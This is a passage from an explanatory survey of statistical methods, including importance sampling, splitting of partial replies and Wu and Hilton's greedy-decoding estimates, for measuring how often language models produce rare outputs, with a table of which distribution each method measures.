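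The researchers tested the method on more than 300 kinds of output from GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The rarest had a probability of about 10^(−9), and they had independent estimates of the true probabilities. For one family of outputs, defined by the tokens they contain, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling when the probability was below 10^(−7), even counting the training of the proposal. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for such outputs were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability. A set of 128 plain samples would almost always contain no such output.

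Liu and colleagues need no proposal because they sample only from the original model. They generate many replies in parallel and pause them at intervals. At each pause, they copy partial replies that seem likely to become harmful, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

For example, suppose 100 partial replies each have a weight of 0.01 and one of them looks suspicious. The program makes 50 copies of that one, each with a weight of 0.0002, and keeps 50 of the others, each with a weight of 0.0198. If 5 of the 50 copies become harmful and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0002, or 1 in 1,000. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the program groups the replies. A poor grouping only makes the estimate less precise, because the program then copies replies that stay harmless.

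### Rare prompts with greedy decoding

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ask how likely a random prompt is to make a model output a particular token under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the prompt. They tested models with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of Spanish words or pieces of Python code. For each, they chose 256 target tokens that a random prompt elicits with probability between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5). They had measured these probabilities with about 4.3 billion prompts, and they tested how well other methods could estimate them when each was allowed only 65,536 runs of the model.

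Two of the methods use importance sampling, with gradients to guide the search towards prompts that raise the target's logit. Another method records the final hidden vectors from ordinary prompts, without searching for one that produces the target. It splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part as if the parts were independent. This gives n² combinations from n vectors, and the estimated probability is the share of combinations that would make the target rank first. Both approaches gave better estimates than plain sampling, and importance sampling gave the best.

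Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods that estimate an output's probability without searching for an input that produces it, because a search can fail where an estimate is easy. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input with a given hash is computationally infeasible, but treating the output as random gives each hash a probability of about 2^(−256). An attacker who knows that an output has positive probability, or even knows the probability, may therefore be no closer to finding a prompt that elicits it.

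Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, the prompt search often finds no working prompt and returns an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton's error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero, so before applying it they adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not normally know. The method that recombines hidden vectors tends to overestimate probabilities because it treats uncorrelated parts of the vectors as independent, which they may not be.

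Their alternative breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a set of hidden vectors, keeps those that come closest to making the target rank first, makes varied copies of them, and repeats with a stricter cutoff. If a tenth of the vectors pass at each of nine cutoffs, the estimate is 10^(−9), although no single step involves an event rarer than one in ten. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, this method beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

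The new method draws vectors from a distribution fitted to real ones, so it may count vectors that no prompt produces. The outputs in both studies are also single tokens from very small models. Wu and Hilton note that an operator could filter out a single worrying token, but the behaviour people fear involves long outputs.

### Which distribution each method measures

Several of these methods can measure either the model distribution or the deployed one, depending on how the tester sets them up.

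| Method | What varies | Distribution measured |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling from a live service | Reply | Deployed |
| Repeated sampling from downloaded weights | Reply | Deployed, under the tester's own settings |
| Adding up log-probabilities | Nothing | Model, unless the tester applies the decoding rule at every step |
| Importance sampling over replies | Reply | Whichever distribution supplies P |
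| Copying and dropping partial replies | Reply | Whichever distribution the program samples from |
| Wu and Hilton's estimates | Prompt | Deployed, under greedy decoding |

Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95. When their trained model no longer solved a question, top-p may have removed tokens that a correct answer needed, in which case more attempts at the same settings would never find that answer. Angell and colleagues sampled replies at temperature 1, which is closer to the model distribution, so a service with stricter truncation could produce fewer of the harmful replies they counted.
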